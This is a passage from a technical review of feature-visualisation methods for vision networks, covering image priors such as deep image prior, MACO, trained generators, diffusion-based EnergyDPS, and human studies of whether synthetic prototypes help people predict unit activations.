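Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced the penalties with a second network that has not learned from any images. This network, f, turns a fixed array of random noise, z, into an image. The search changes the network's weights θ instead of the pixels:

θ* = argmin_θ ‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖²

x* = f_θ*(z)

The search starts from random weights, looks for weights θ* whose image has the target code Φ₀, and returns that image. The only information about images in general comes from the network's structure, such as its use of the same filters at every position.

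The default generator has about two million weights, about 13 times the number of pixel values in an AlexNet input. It can produce almost any image, including noise, so the prior works mainly by making some images slower to reach than others. Ulyanov and colleagues showed this by fitting the generator to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The search fitted the first two much faster than the last two.

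The result therefore depends on when the search stops. In one example, the generator had to reproduce a heavily compressed JPEG photograph. After 2,400 steps, it showed most of the photograph without the blocks and halos that compression creates. After 50,000 steps, it had reproduced those faults too.

Ulyanov and colleagues tested how much a network's structure contributes without training by using the method to enlarge small images fourfold. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. On a standard set of five images, the untrained generator scored 29.9 decibels, compared with 28.4 for ordinary interpolation and 32.1 for a network trained on many images. It closed about two fifths of the gap between interpolation and the trained network, and a similar share on a second set of 14 images.

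Ulyanov and colleagues also inverted AlexNet's codes and compared the results by eye with those of two earlier methods. Their pictures were much clearer than those made with the penalty on neighbouring pixels, especially for the first two fully connected layers, where the older pictures were noisy. The pictures were also more informative than the blurred averages from Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained inverter. Ulyanov and colleagues emphasise that their prior, unlike the trained inverter's, is not biased towards a particular training set.

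An untrained generator still has biases from its design. When Ulyanov and colleagues used one to fill holes in photographs, it extended textures from the surrounding area into the gap. In a reconstruction, a texture that continues across the picture could likewise come from the generator instead of the code. In the hole-filling experiments, deeper generators gave better results, while adding connections that skip layers made the results much worse. One could check a reconstruction by repeating it with a different generator, since details that change with the generator do not come from the code alone.

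### Fixed magnitude, free phase

MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), the method of Fel and colleagues, also represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. In one dimension, a wave has the form r · cos(kx + φ). Increasing r makes the stripes stronger, and changing φ slides them sideways. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their averages over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and lets the search change only the phases:

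φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}))) ], where r = E_x[ |F(x)| ]

x* = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ*})

Here a is the response of the chosen unit, τ is a random transformation, and E_x is the average over the photographs. The only transformations the method needs are crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average and a small amount of random noise. It has no penalty weight to tune, and it halves the number of values to search for. Fel and colleagues also use it for inversion, with a different objective.

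Fel and colleagues developed MACO after examining prototypes of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer (ViT), made with the method of *Feature Visualization*. On average, these prototypes had much stronger fine waves than photographs do, a problem that older networks such as VGG had not shown. Fel and colleagues suspect that giving broad waves more weight is no longer enough in very deep networks. MACO prevents the excess directly by fixing the magnitudes.

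MACO leaves the phases free because experiments on human vision indicate that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The evidence cited for this is mixed, since Guyader and colleagues (2004) describe rapid scene categorisation as based on magnitude. But in MACO everything specific to a prototype has to be in the phases, because the magnitudes are the same for every unit and every network.

This constraint can also add content. The sum of the squared magnitudes determines an image's overall contrast, so every image the formula can produce has the same contrast and the same amount of fine detail. If a unit responds best to a small object against a clear sky, the search cannot produce exactly that picture, because it has to put the remaining detail somewhere, for example in the background.

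A transparency mask can make such additions less distracting. MACO averages the strength of the gradient at each pixel over the search and fades out the areas where it is low. The mask shows where the search concentrated its changes, but does not prove that the visible parts are what the network uses in real photographs.

### How MACO compares with earlier methods

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization* and with a search that changes pixels directly. They excluded methods with trained generators, whose images would look natural regardless of the network under study. They made 500 class prototypes with each method for two transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and a convolutional classifier, ResNetV2. Both earlier methods used ten transformations.

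The first measure is the distance between a prototype and real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The second, FID, compares the prototypes as a group with real photographs, using the features of another classifier. Lower is better for both. The third is how often six other classifiers assign the prototypes to their intended classes. The table gives the average over the six for the two methods that were compared in this way.

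| Measure | Network | MACO | Fourier method | Pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs | FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| | ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| | ViT | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| | ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 346 |
| Accuracy of other classifiers | FlexiViT | 81% | 40% | – |
| | ViT | 64% | 40% | – |
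| | ResNetV2 | 91% | 38% | – |

MACO did best on every measure, but its advantage in FID was small, at less than 2% for ResNetV2. The third measure, which uses classifiers that had no part in the search, shows the clearest difference. Its drawback for finding faults is that other classifiers may not recognise a prototype that correctly shows a peculiarity of one network, and the prototype will then score badly.

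Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one after another, using FlexiViT. The distances in this test are not directly comparable with those above.

| Version | Distance from real photographs | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Without the mask and crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Without the mask, crops and noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
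| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The fixed magnitudes contribute little on their own. Without transformations, MACO's distance from real photographs is only 4% lower than the Fourier method's, and its FID is 4% higher. Most of the improvement in FID comes from the random crops. MACO's advantage therefore seems to depend on combining the magnitudes with suitable transformations.

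Without the mask and transformations, MACO's prototypes raised the class score to 11.7, more than twice the score of the complete version. The most natural prototype is therefore not the one that activates the unit most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that exposing a misleading feature may require an image whose magnitudes differ from those of photographs.

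### Generic priors in current use

Researchers still use both the old and new generic priors. In 2025, *SALVE* used the two simple penalties, and Onoo and colleagues used a deep image prior. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as a way to visualise concepts inside large vision models.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO to make an image for the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then looks for descriptions that match it. To check the images, the researchers made them for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested whether the classifier gave each image the same class as its photograph.

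For two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, it did so in 92% of cases, but for ViT in only 11%. The ViT figure rose to 99% when the researchers instead maximised features from a sparse autoencoder trained on ViT's codes. They attribute the initial failure to transformers mixing several features in each neuron. MACO used the same prior in both tests, so a natural-image prior cannot compensate for a poorly chosen target.

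Even with the autoencoder, the images reproduced only part of ViT's response to the photographs. The class scores of each image and its original photograph had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.74 for ResNet-50 without an autoencoder.

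## What changes when the prior is learned from images?

A generic prior can make a picture smooth, but it contains no information about what a dog or a church looks like. A prior learned from photographs does, so it can assemble parts into whole objects with convincing textures, which makes the prototypes much more realistic. However, some details may come from the learned prior and not from the network under study. Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained inverter, for example, coloured grass green from descriptors that contain no colour. A reconstruction can at least be checked for such details against the original photograph, but this isn't possible for a prototype because it has no original.

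Methods with a learned prior differ mainly in what the search changes, which can be the input of an image generator, the pixels, a text prompt, or the steps a diffusion model takes to produce an image.

### Searching the input of a trained generator

A generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers, y, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for the list whose image most strongly activates a chosen unit:

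y* = argmax_y [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

x* = G(y*)

Here a is the unit's response, and λ weights a small penalty on long codes. The gradient passes from the unit back to the image and then through the generator G to the code y, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The search can only reach images that G can produce, and each step changes many pixels at once.

The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who trained it on ImageNet to invert the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet. Its images had to match the original photographs in both pixels and features. They also had to fool a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell generated images from real ones. This requirement discourages the blurred averages that come from minimising pixel error alone.

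Generators for CaffeNet's convolutional layers reconstruct photographs better than those for its fully connected layers, but they gave worse prototypes, full of repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, while the numbers in a fully connected code describe the whole image. With a convolutional code, the search would have to adjust every area separately, without any shared information about whether the picture contains one robin or four.

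The prototypes were the most realistic of their time. But Nguyen and colleagues had chosen the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a unit.

Image quality also depended on the network under study. The same generator gave clear images for a network trained to classify places, whose architecture was similar to CaffeNet's. Quality fell for GoogLeNet and further for ResNet-50, whose architecture differs more from CaffeNet's. Greater depth may also have weakened the gradients. Either way, the generator may suit one network better than another, so one cannot attribute a difference between their prototypes to what the networks have learned.

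### Does the picture show the unit or the generator?

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks, each with 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and half contained altered copies. For the first network, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters. For the second, they reordered the colour channels, and for the third, they blurred the photographs. They then made prototypes with the original generator, which had learned only from ordinary photographs.

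The prototypes for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, the wrong colours, or washed-out detail, depending on how the class had been altered. Those for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects and realistic colours. Both sets used the same generator, so the difference must have come from the units.

This is good evidence that the generator does not determine everything in a prototype, but it does not show that every detail comes from the unit. Each alteration affected every training image in its classes, so it was an unusually strong signal. All three networks also had CaffeNet's architecture, which the generator works best with. And the generator produced poor human and animal faces, so the prototype of a unit that responds to faces could lack a clear face.

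A second experiment examined prototypes that showed only part of an object, such as patches of fur for a breed of dog. Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes, moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into separate classes, and trained a new network. The prototypes for the new classes showed an entire school bus with wheels and windows, and a tabby cat standing up, which shows that the generator could draw these views. The views had probably been missing before because they were rare in training. Only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs showed a standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird whose prototypes did show the whole animal.

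A prototype made with a generator can also suggest a fault in the network that researchers can then check without the generator. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that a captioning network would caption as a bird sitting on a branch. The search produced only branches and trees, without birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The edited photograph is stronger evidence of the fault than the generated images because the generator had no part in making it.

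### Matching the features of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object to generators because it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the generator. Their method changes pixels directly and takes its information about natural images from the network under study. It runs a set of real reference images through the network and records how strongly each channel responds across each image. It then searches for an image that produces similar distributions of responses in those channels, instead of one that maximises a response.

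To compare two distributions, the method sorts the values. Suppose that a channel's responses at four positions are (4, 1, 5, 3) in the computed image and (0, 6, 1, 0) in the reference image. In ascending order, the reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The method assigns the largest reference value to the position with the largest computed response, the second largest to the next, and so on, which gives the target (1, 0, 6, 0). The loss is the mean squared difference:

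[ (4 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² + (5 − 6)² + (3 − 0)² ] / 4 = 5

The search therefore strengthens one response and weakens the others. Activation maximisation would reward a picture with the same pattern at all four positions, but this loss penalises the repetition unless the reference images also contain it. The loss does not depend on where the responses occur in the reference image, which may be one reason VITAL still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

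With several reference images, the method averages their sorted values. The references for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for an intermediate unit are the image patches that activate it most. But a patch that activates a beak detector may also contain grass, and matching all the patch's features would reproduce the grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's response back through the network and assigns each earlier activation a share of that response. Grass that did not contribute to the beak detector's response then has little weight.

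Görgün and colleagues tested class prototypes by checking whether the network under study assigned each one to the right class, and whether CLIP did so when choosing among the class names. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but maximises the class score as well.

| Images | ResNet50, own label | ResNet50, CLIP's label | ViT-L-16, own label | ViT-L-16, CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
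| Real photographs | – | 69% | – | 65% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 99.8% | 68% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | – | – |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 44% | 4% |
| Fourier method | 21% | 7% | 25% | 2% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images about as often as real photographs. The size of VITAL's advantage over MACO is less certain, because Fel and colleagues had found that other classifiers recognised 91% of MACO's prototypes for a different ResNet. MACO's results therefore seem to depend heavily on the network, the settings and the model used to recognise the images.

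VITAL still leaves it uncertain where details come from, because the reference photographs replace the generator as a possible source. For a class, the basic loss rewards resemblance to photographs with the right label, as represented in the network's earlier layers, and does not include the class score. If most photographs of a fish show an angler holding it, the prototype may include the angler whether or not the class score depends on one. When the network labels the prototype correctly, this shows that the image as a whole is sufficient for the class, but not that each visible part contributes. Görgün and colleagues also tried relevance weighting for classes, which should reduce this problem to the extent that the relevance scores are accurate.

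### Optimising a text prompt

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, and many such models accept a text prompt that guides the result. *Diffexplainer* (2024) introduced a method that leaves the diffusion model unchanged and searches for a prompt whose images activate a chosen unit:

c* = argmax_c E[ s(x) ], where x is an image generated from prompt c

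Here s(x) is the unit's activation. The prompt c is "soft", meaning its vectors need not correspond to words, so a person can look at the images but not read the prompt.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires the prompt to be made of real words. It gives the language model BERT a sentence with gaps, preceded by a few adjustable vectors. BERT fills the gaps, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion generates an image from the resulting prompt, and the classifier responds to the image. The gradient passes back through all three models to the adjustable vectors, the only part that changes. When the target is a class, the search maximises the logarithm of its probability rather than its score.

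After so many steps, the gradient was often too weak to be useful. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore record the words that have produced the strongest average response so far, and also train the vectors to make BERT predict those words. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, this raised the average number of successful images from 12 to 75 out of 100. A vision-language model then describes the images, and the descriptions are used to write a report on the classifier's biases.

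The same test compared DEXTER with simpler prompts. It used features of the object itself ("core" features) for 15 of the classes and features that tend to accompany the object ("spurious" features) for the other 15. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that activated the target class.

| Prompt | Core features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86 | 43 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 79 | 41 |
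| Caption from DiffExplainer | 48 | 33 |
| DEXTER | 88 | 63 |

For core features, the class name alone did almost as well as the optimised prompt. Stable Diffusion can already draw these classes, so its images activate the classifier even when the classifier did not influence them. A high activation is therefore weak evidence that the picture shows anything specific to this classifier. The spurious features are more informative, because optimisation found prompts that worked better than the class name. For "dog sled", none of the classifier's five most active features included a sled.

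Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether BERT or Stable Diffusion had biased the results by starting some searches from misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class. These searches still found features of the right class, which shows that they can recover from a misleading prompt. But a correct prompt can also add irrelevant content. "Sled" may produce snow because photographs of sleds usually contain it, whether or not the classifier responds to snow.

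Carnemolla and colleagues ran a more direct check by adding the most prominent visual cue from each written report to the prompt. The classifier's activation increased, which supports the claim that the cue matters to it. They also used the discovered words to find groups of photographs on which a hair-colour classifier performed badly, such as blond men, and then retrained it with a method that protects such groups. Accuracy on the worst group was 91%, compared with 48% for ordinary training. A method that found its words in the training data reached 90%.

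### The distribution closest to natural images

The 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues treats the problem as one of finding a whole distribution of images instead of one best image. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of the chosen feature. The aim is to find a distribution q whose average activation is at least some level m and which is otherwise as close as possible to p. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

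KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all images. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The solution has the form

q_b(x) = p(x) exp(b · s(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(b · s(x))

The number b sets how much weight the activation has, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes four steps, in which E_q[s] stands for the average activation under q:

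1. For any distribution q, substituting the formula for q_b into the divergence gives KL(q‖q_b) = KL(q‖p) − b · E_q[s] + log Z.
2. The left side cannot be negative, so KL(q‖p) ≥ b · E_q[s] − log Z.
3. If q meets the requirement, then E_q[s] ≥ m, so KL(q‖p) ≥ b · m − log Z. No permitted distribution can be closer to p than this.
4. Choose b so that q_b has an average activation of exactly m. Setting q = q_b in step 1 makes the left side zero, so q_b reaches the limit. For any other permitted q the left side is positive, so q is further from p.

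The average activation increases with b, so a simple numerical search can find the right b. If natural images already reach the required level, b is 0 and q equals p.

Suppose there are only two types of image. The first makes up 90% of natural images and has an activation of 0, and the second makes up 10% and has an activation of 2. With b = 1, their weights are 0.9 · e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives shares of about 0.55 and 0.45. The second type is now much more common, and the average activation has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, but the first type remains, whereas any cutoff between 0 and 2 would remove it.

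The cutoff in this example also reaches a higher average activation, so the comparison is not quite fair. With three types of image, one can compare the two approaches at the same average:

| | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Average activation | KL from natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cutoff above 0 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.92 |
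| Soft weighting, b = 1.31 | 19% | 36% | 44% | 1.25 | 0.51 |

The soft weighting reaches the same average as the cutoff while departing less from natural images, as the proof guarantees. It also includes more of the most active type. Zhou and colleagues criticise searches of a photograph collection partly for this reason. A cutoff tends to select many images that only just pass it, and moving it slightly can replace many of them. Taking only the few strongest photographs avoids the cutoff but shows only the extremes of one collection.

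### The peak and the range of a distribution

The logarithm of the new distribution is

log q_b(x) = log p(x) + b · s(x) − log Z

The last term is the same for every image, so maximising activation plus the log-probability of the image finds the peak of q_b, its most probable image. Ordinary activation maximisation uses a penalty R instead and finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). If s is the log-probability of a class and b = 1, the formula matches the one Montavon and colleagues gave for class prototypes.

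A peak can be a poor summary of a distribution. In the two-type example with b = 1, the peak is the first type, which does not activate the feature. Raising b to 1.2 lowers the first type's share only from 55% to 45%, but the peak switches to the second type. Sampling, which draws images in proportion to their probability, would show both types at both values of b.

In high dimensions, the peak of a distribution may not resemble any typical sample. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with independent random values from a standard normal distribution. If every pixel value of an AlexNet input came from this distribution, the most probable image would be zero everywhere, a uniform grey. But samples would look like noise, and their distance from the grey image would be close to √154,587, or about 393. The chance of drawing one within half that distance is practically zero. Natural images have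 a very different distribution, so the example shows only that a peak can be unrepresentative, not how unrepresentative a particular prototype is.

The idea of sampling is older than the 2026 paper. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search in which each step combines a move towards a higher probability of the chosen class, a move towards a more natural image, and a little random noise. The noise keeps the search visiting different images instead of settling at a peak. The researchers report that this version, which also had a better prior for the generator's code, gave more varied images than the original generator method. Zhou and colleagues extend the approach from classes to any feature with a differentiable activation.

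### Steering a diffusion model with a feature

EnergyDPS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as its approximation of p. At each step, the diffusion model estimates what the current noisy image x_i would look like without noise. This estimate, x̂₀, goes through the network under study, which gives the feature's activation. The method then takes the usual denoising step and adds a push in the direction that increases the activation:

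x_{i−1} = (usual denoised image) + ζ · b · ∇s(x̂₀)

Here ∇s(x̂₀) is the gradient with respect to the noisy image x_i, and ζ is a step size. The method needs no text prompt and no further training, so it can use the same diffusion model for thousands of features. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) had already steered a diffusion model in a similar way to make images that activate a chosen region of the human visual cortex.

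The images are only approximate samples from q_b, because the proof that this procedure samples from q_b applies to an ideal version. The exact correction at each step depends on the desired distribution with the corresponding amount of noise added, which nobody can compute directly. Zhou and colleagues use the activation of the estimated clean image instead. They also switch off the push when the activation exceeds a set limit, and the formula for q_b does not include this cutoff.

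*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses a diffusion model to supply only the starting image. The method strengthens the chosen feature while the image is being generated, then optimises the result. According to the paper, restricting the whole search to a generator's images gives stronger guarantees, but a plausible start is enough because the search tends to settle at the nearest interpretable maximum. The diffusion model is also the network under study.

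### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues applied EnergyDPS to features that a sparse autoencoder variant found in an intermediate layer of the vision model DINOv3. They compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features, adjusting each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated each feature most. QualiCLIP and NRQM measure image quality automatically, without a reference image, and higher scores are better. The times are for one image on an H100 graphics processor.

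| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 48 s |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 217 s |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 96 s |

EnergyDPS had the best scores, although it nearly tied with DiffExplainer on NRQM. (The paper's text describes this as a tie with MACO, but its tables show otherwise.) In a deeper layer, EnergyDPS and MACO both scored 0.43 on QualiCLIP. A small blinded rating study also favoured EnergyDPS.

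The results support the paper's criticism of prompts. A prompt can produce only images that the diffusion model associates with some prompt, and many internal features have no obvious verbal description. Zhou and colleagues prove that if no prompt can produce the best distribution, any prompt that reaches the same activation must depart further from natural images. DiffExplainer's pictures often had a different subject from the photographs that activated the same feature. DEXTER, which allows only real words, did worse still, reaching an activation of only 1.4 on a feature that seemed to represent wing-like shapes, compared with about 15 for the other methods. The paper reports this comparison for only one feature, and DEXTER's own published tests mainly concern classes.

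The evidence against activation maximisation is weaker. In a two-dimensional simulation, regularised optimisation departed much further from the natural distribution than EnergyDPS did. But the optimisation's penalty favoured points higher on the vertical axis, regardless of how the data were distributed, while EnergyDPS had the exact gradient of the true distribution. The simulation therefore shows that a badly chosen prior gives bad results. It doesn't test carefully designed priors such as MACO's.

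For one feature, sampled images with moderate activation showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. As the activation increased, a tennis ball appeared in every image and the surroundings became more varied. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activation might conclude that the feature detects balls and miss its weaker response to courts.

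### What does the diffusion prior contribute?

The formula for q_b shows exactly where the prior matters. For any two images x₁ and x₂,

q_b(x₁) / q_b(x₂) = [ p(x₁) / p(x₂) ] · exp( b · [s(x₁) − s(x₂)] )

If both images activate the feature equally, the exponential is 1 and the prior alone determines which appears more often. For example, if a feature responds equally to red and blue hearts, but red hearts are nine times as common in the prior, nine out of ten hearts in the samples will be red. A viewer could easily conclude that the feature responds more strongly to red. Even a perfect sampler would produce this result, because staying close to natural images is part of the objective.

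The prior can also hide images that the network responds to. If a strange texture is a million times less probable under the prior than an ordinary photograph, then with b = 1 its activation must be about 13.8 higher than the photograph's for the two to be equally likely to appear. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

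Zhou and colleagues added a second target to EnergyDPS, which rewarded resemblance to a written description of a great white shark. The content of the images changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, so images with very different content can produce similar activations. They present this as a warning against adding outside objectives. The same reasoning applies to the diffusion prior, which also influences the content and is not part of the network under study.

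They tested the prior more directly by replacing it with a diffusion model trained only on faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and NRQM hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But 0.48 is higher than MACO's 0.42, even though a model of faces is unsuitable for many of the features. The measures evidently give higher scores to images that look good, and they can't be used to determine whether the content comes from the feature.

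In another test, they generated 2,000 images for one feature at each of several strengths and compared them with unguided images from the same diffusion model. The higher the activation, the more the guided images differed from the unguided ones as a group. The results therefore depend on the feature as well as the prior.

Comparing guided and unguided images could also help to identify what the feature contributes. In the hearts example, guidance would make hearts more common, but the proportion that are red would stay the same. The comparison would not settle every case. If hearts usually appear on pink paper, guidance would make pink paper more common too, even if the feature ignores it. To test whether the feature responds to the paper's colour, one would have to change that colour in an image and measure the activation again.

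EnergyDPS still has the drawbacks of a learned prior, but it defines the prior's role precisely enough to test. It would be useful to repeat the experiment that Nguyen and colleagues ran on their generator in 2016, this time with a diffusion model. Researchers could train a network on rearranged, recoloured or blurred photographs and see whether a diffusion model trained only on ordinary photographs can still reveal the alteration.

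## Do artificial prototypes help people predict a network's responses?

A prototype can look realistic without helping anyone understand the unit it represents. Automatic measures, such as FID or the label another classifier gives the picture, do not show whether it helps. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's study, 13 people compared reconstructions but judged only how readable they were. Later studies have asked participants to predict how a unit will respond to new photographs.

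### The forward-prediction test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception V1, the ImageNet classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied. Each unit was a channel, and its response was its average activation over all positions before the nonlinear step, so it could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

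In the standard version of the test, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that produce very negative responses. Between the two sets are two new ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the channel's range. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the channel more strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and learns the correct answer. Someone guessing would be right about half the time.

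The reference images are either prototypes, made as in *Feature Visualization*, or other photographs from the two ends of the range. A third condition has no reference images. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. The experimenter described the strongly activating images to participants without a technical background as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

The first experiment covered 45 channels and had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. The prototypes helped them choose correctly 82% of the time, compared with close to chance without any reference images. Photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, raised this to 92%. With photographs, participants' correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average than with prototypes, and they were more often very confident.

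### How robust is the advantage of photographs?

The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and covered 80 channels. It varied the number of reference images and whether participants also saw images that produced very negative responses. Participants did better with photographs than with prototypes in all four combinations. With a single strongly activating image, they were right about 65% of the time with a prototype and 73% with a photograph. With nine images from each end of the range, they were right 72% of the time with prototypes and 91% with photographs, so the additional images helped much more when they were photographs.

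Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the first experiment online with 260 people and a subset of the channels. Half the participants saw prototypes and half saw photographs. The difference between the two groups was even larger than in the laboratory.

| Test | Participants | Correct with prototypes | Correct with photographs |
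|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine images from each end | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strongly activating image | 23 | 65% | 73% |
| Online repetition of the first experiment | 260 | 65% | 84% |

In the second experiment, experts and lay people performed about equally well, which suggests that researchers can run such tests with ordinary online participants. Both groups did better with photographs than with artificial prototypes.

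Papers on feature visualisation often show selected examples, which might be unusually clear. To check this, Borowski and colleagues picked nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment because they looked easy to interpret, mostly from a list by Olah and colleagues, and drew the other 36 at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but an analysis combining the two found a small effect. Even for the hand-picked channels, photographs helped more than artificial images.

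Participants disagreed about how intuitive the prototypes were. They rated three sets on a scale from −100 to +100, and the average was close to neutral. A few described the prototypes as exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues found that the easiest channels seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, but the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

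### Other networks and harder questions

Most work on feature visualisation had used Inception V1, a model from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the test to nine models, including Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They drew 84 units at random from each model and collected about 30 answers per unit. In total they gathered more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, including answers they later rejected in quality checks.

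With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. They also used prototypes for the seven convolutional models, and did worse with them on every model. Zimmermann and colleagues made no prototypes for the two transformers because they found no convincing method. One existing procedure gave readable pictures, but it added so much coarse noise at each step that they considered it a random search.

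Poorly chosen settings could have put some models' prototypes at a disadvantage, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran each search for at least 2,500 steps and continued until it stopped making progress. They also tried to make each unit's prototypes as varied as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. Otherwise, they followed the procedure that Olah and colleagues had developed for GoogLeNet.

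The newer models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. When people were shown prototypes, their accuracy tended to fall as the models became better classifiers. An exception was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose prototypes were considerably more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the earlier observation that such networks produce less noise in the search. But even for this model, photographs were far more helpful than prototypes.

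People were also poor judges of whether they had understood a prototype. For almost all models, confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones when people were shown photographs, but with prototypes this was true for two models at most.

All these results come from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs are from the extremes of the unit's range. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme photographs. In the first step, the photograph that activated the unit more was at the 99th percentile, so only one image in a hundred activated the unit more strongly. With the same references, accuracy with prototypes fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

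The images that activate a unit most strongly might form a separate group, with different content from those slightly below them, which would make the references poor guides to the new photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues report no such group in the 15 GoogLeNet units they examined, whose responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. But content could still change gradually across a smooth distribution, like the shift from tennis courts to tennis balls in Zhou and colleagues' DINOv3 feature, and the strongest images would then be an unreliable guide to how the unit behaves on the rest of its range.

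### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argue that prototypes isolate the cause of a response. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for example, usually show the rest of the face too, whereas a prototype might show only the eye. If they are right, prototypes should help people predict how the response changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 18 channels of Inception V1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 90 by 90 pixels, or about 16% of the picture. They placed one square where it reduced the channel's response the most and the other where it reduced the response the least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more strongly.

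The experiment compared five kinds of reference images, each with 50 online participants:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine prototypes | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four prototypes | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important square | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference images helped a little, with no significant differences among them. The mixture had no measurable advantage, although Olah and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of image together. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers answered all the questions themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

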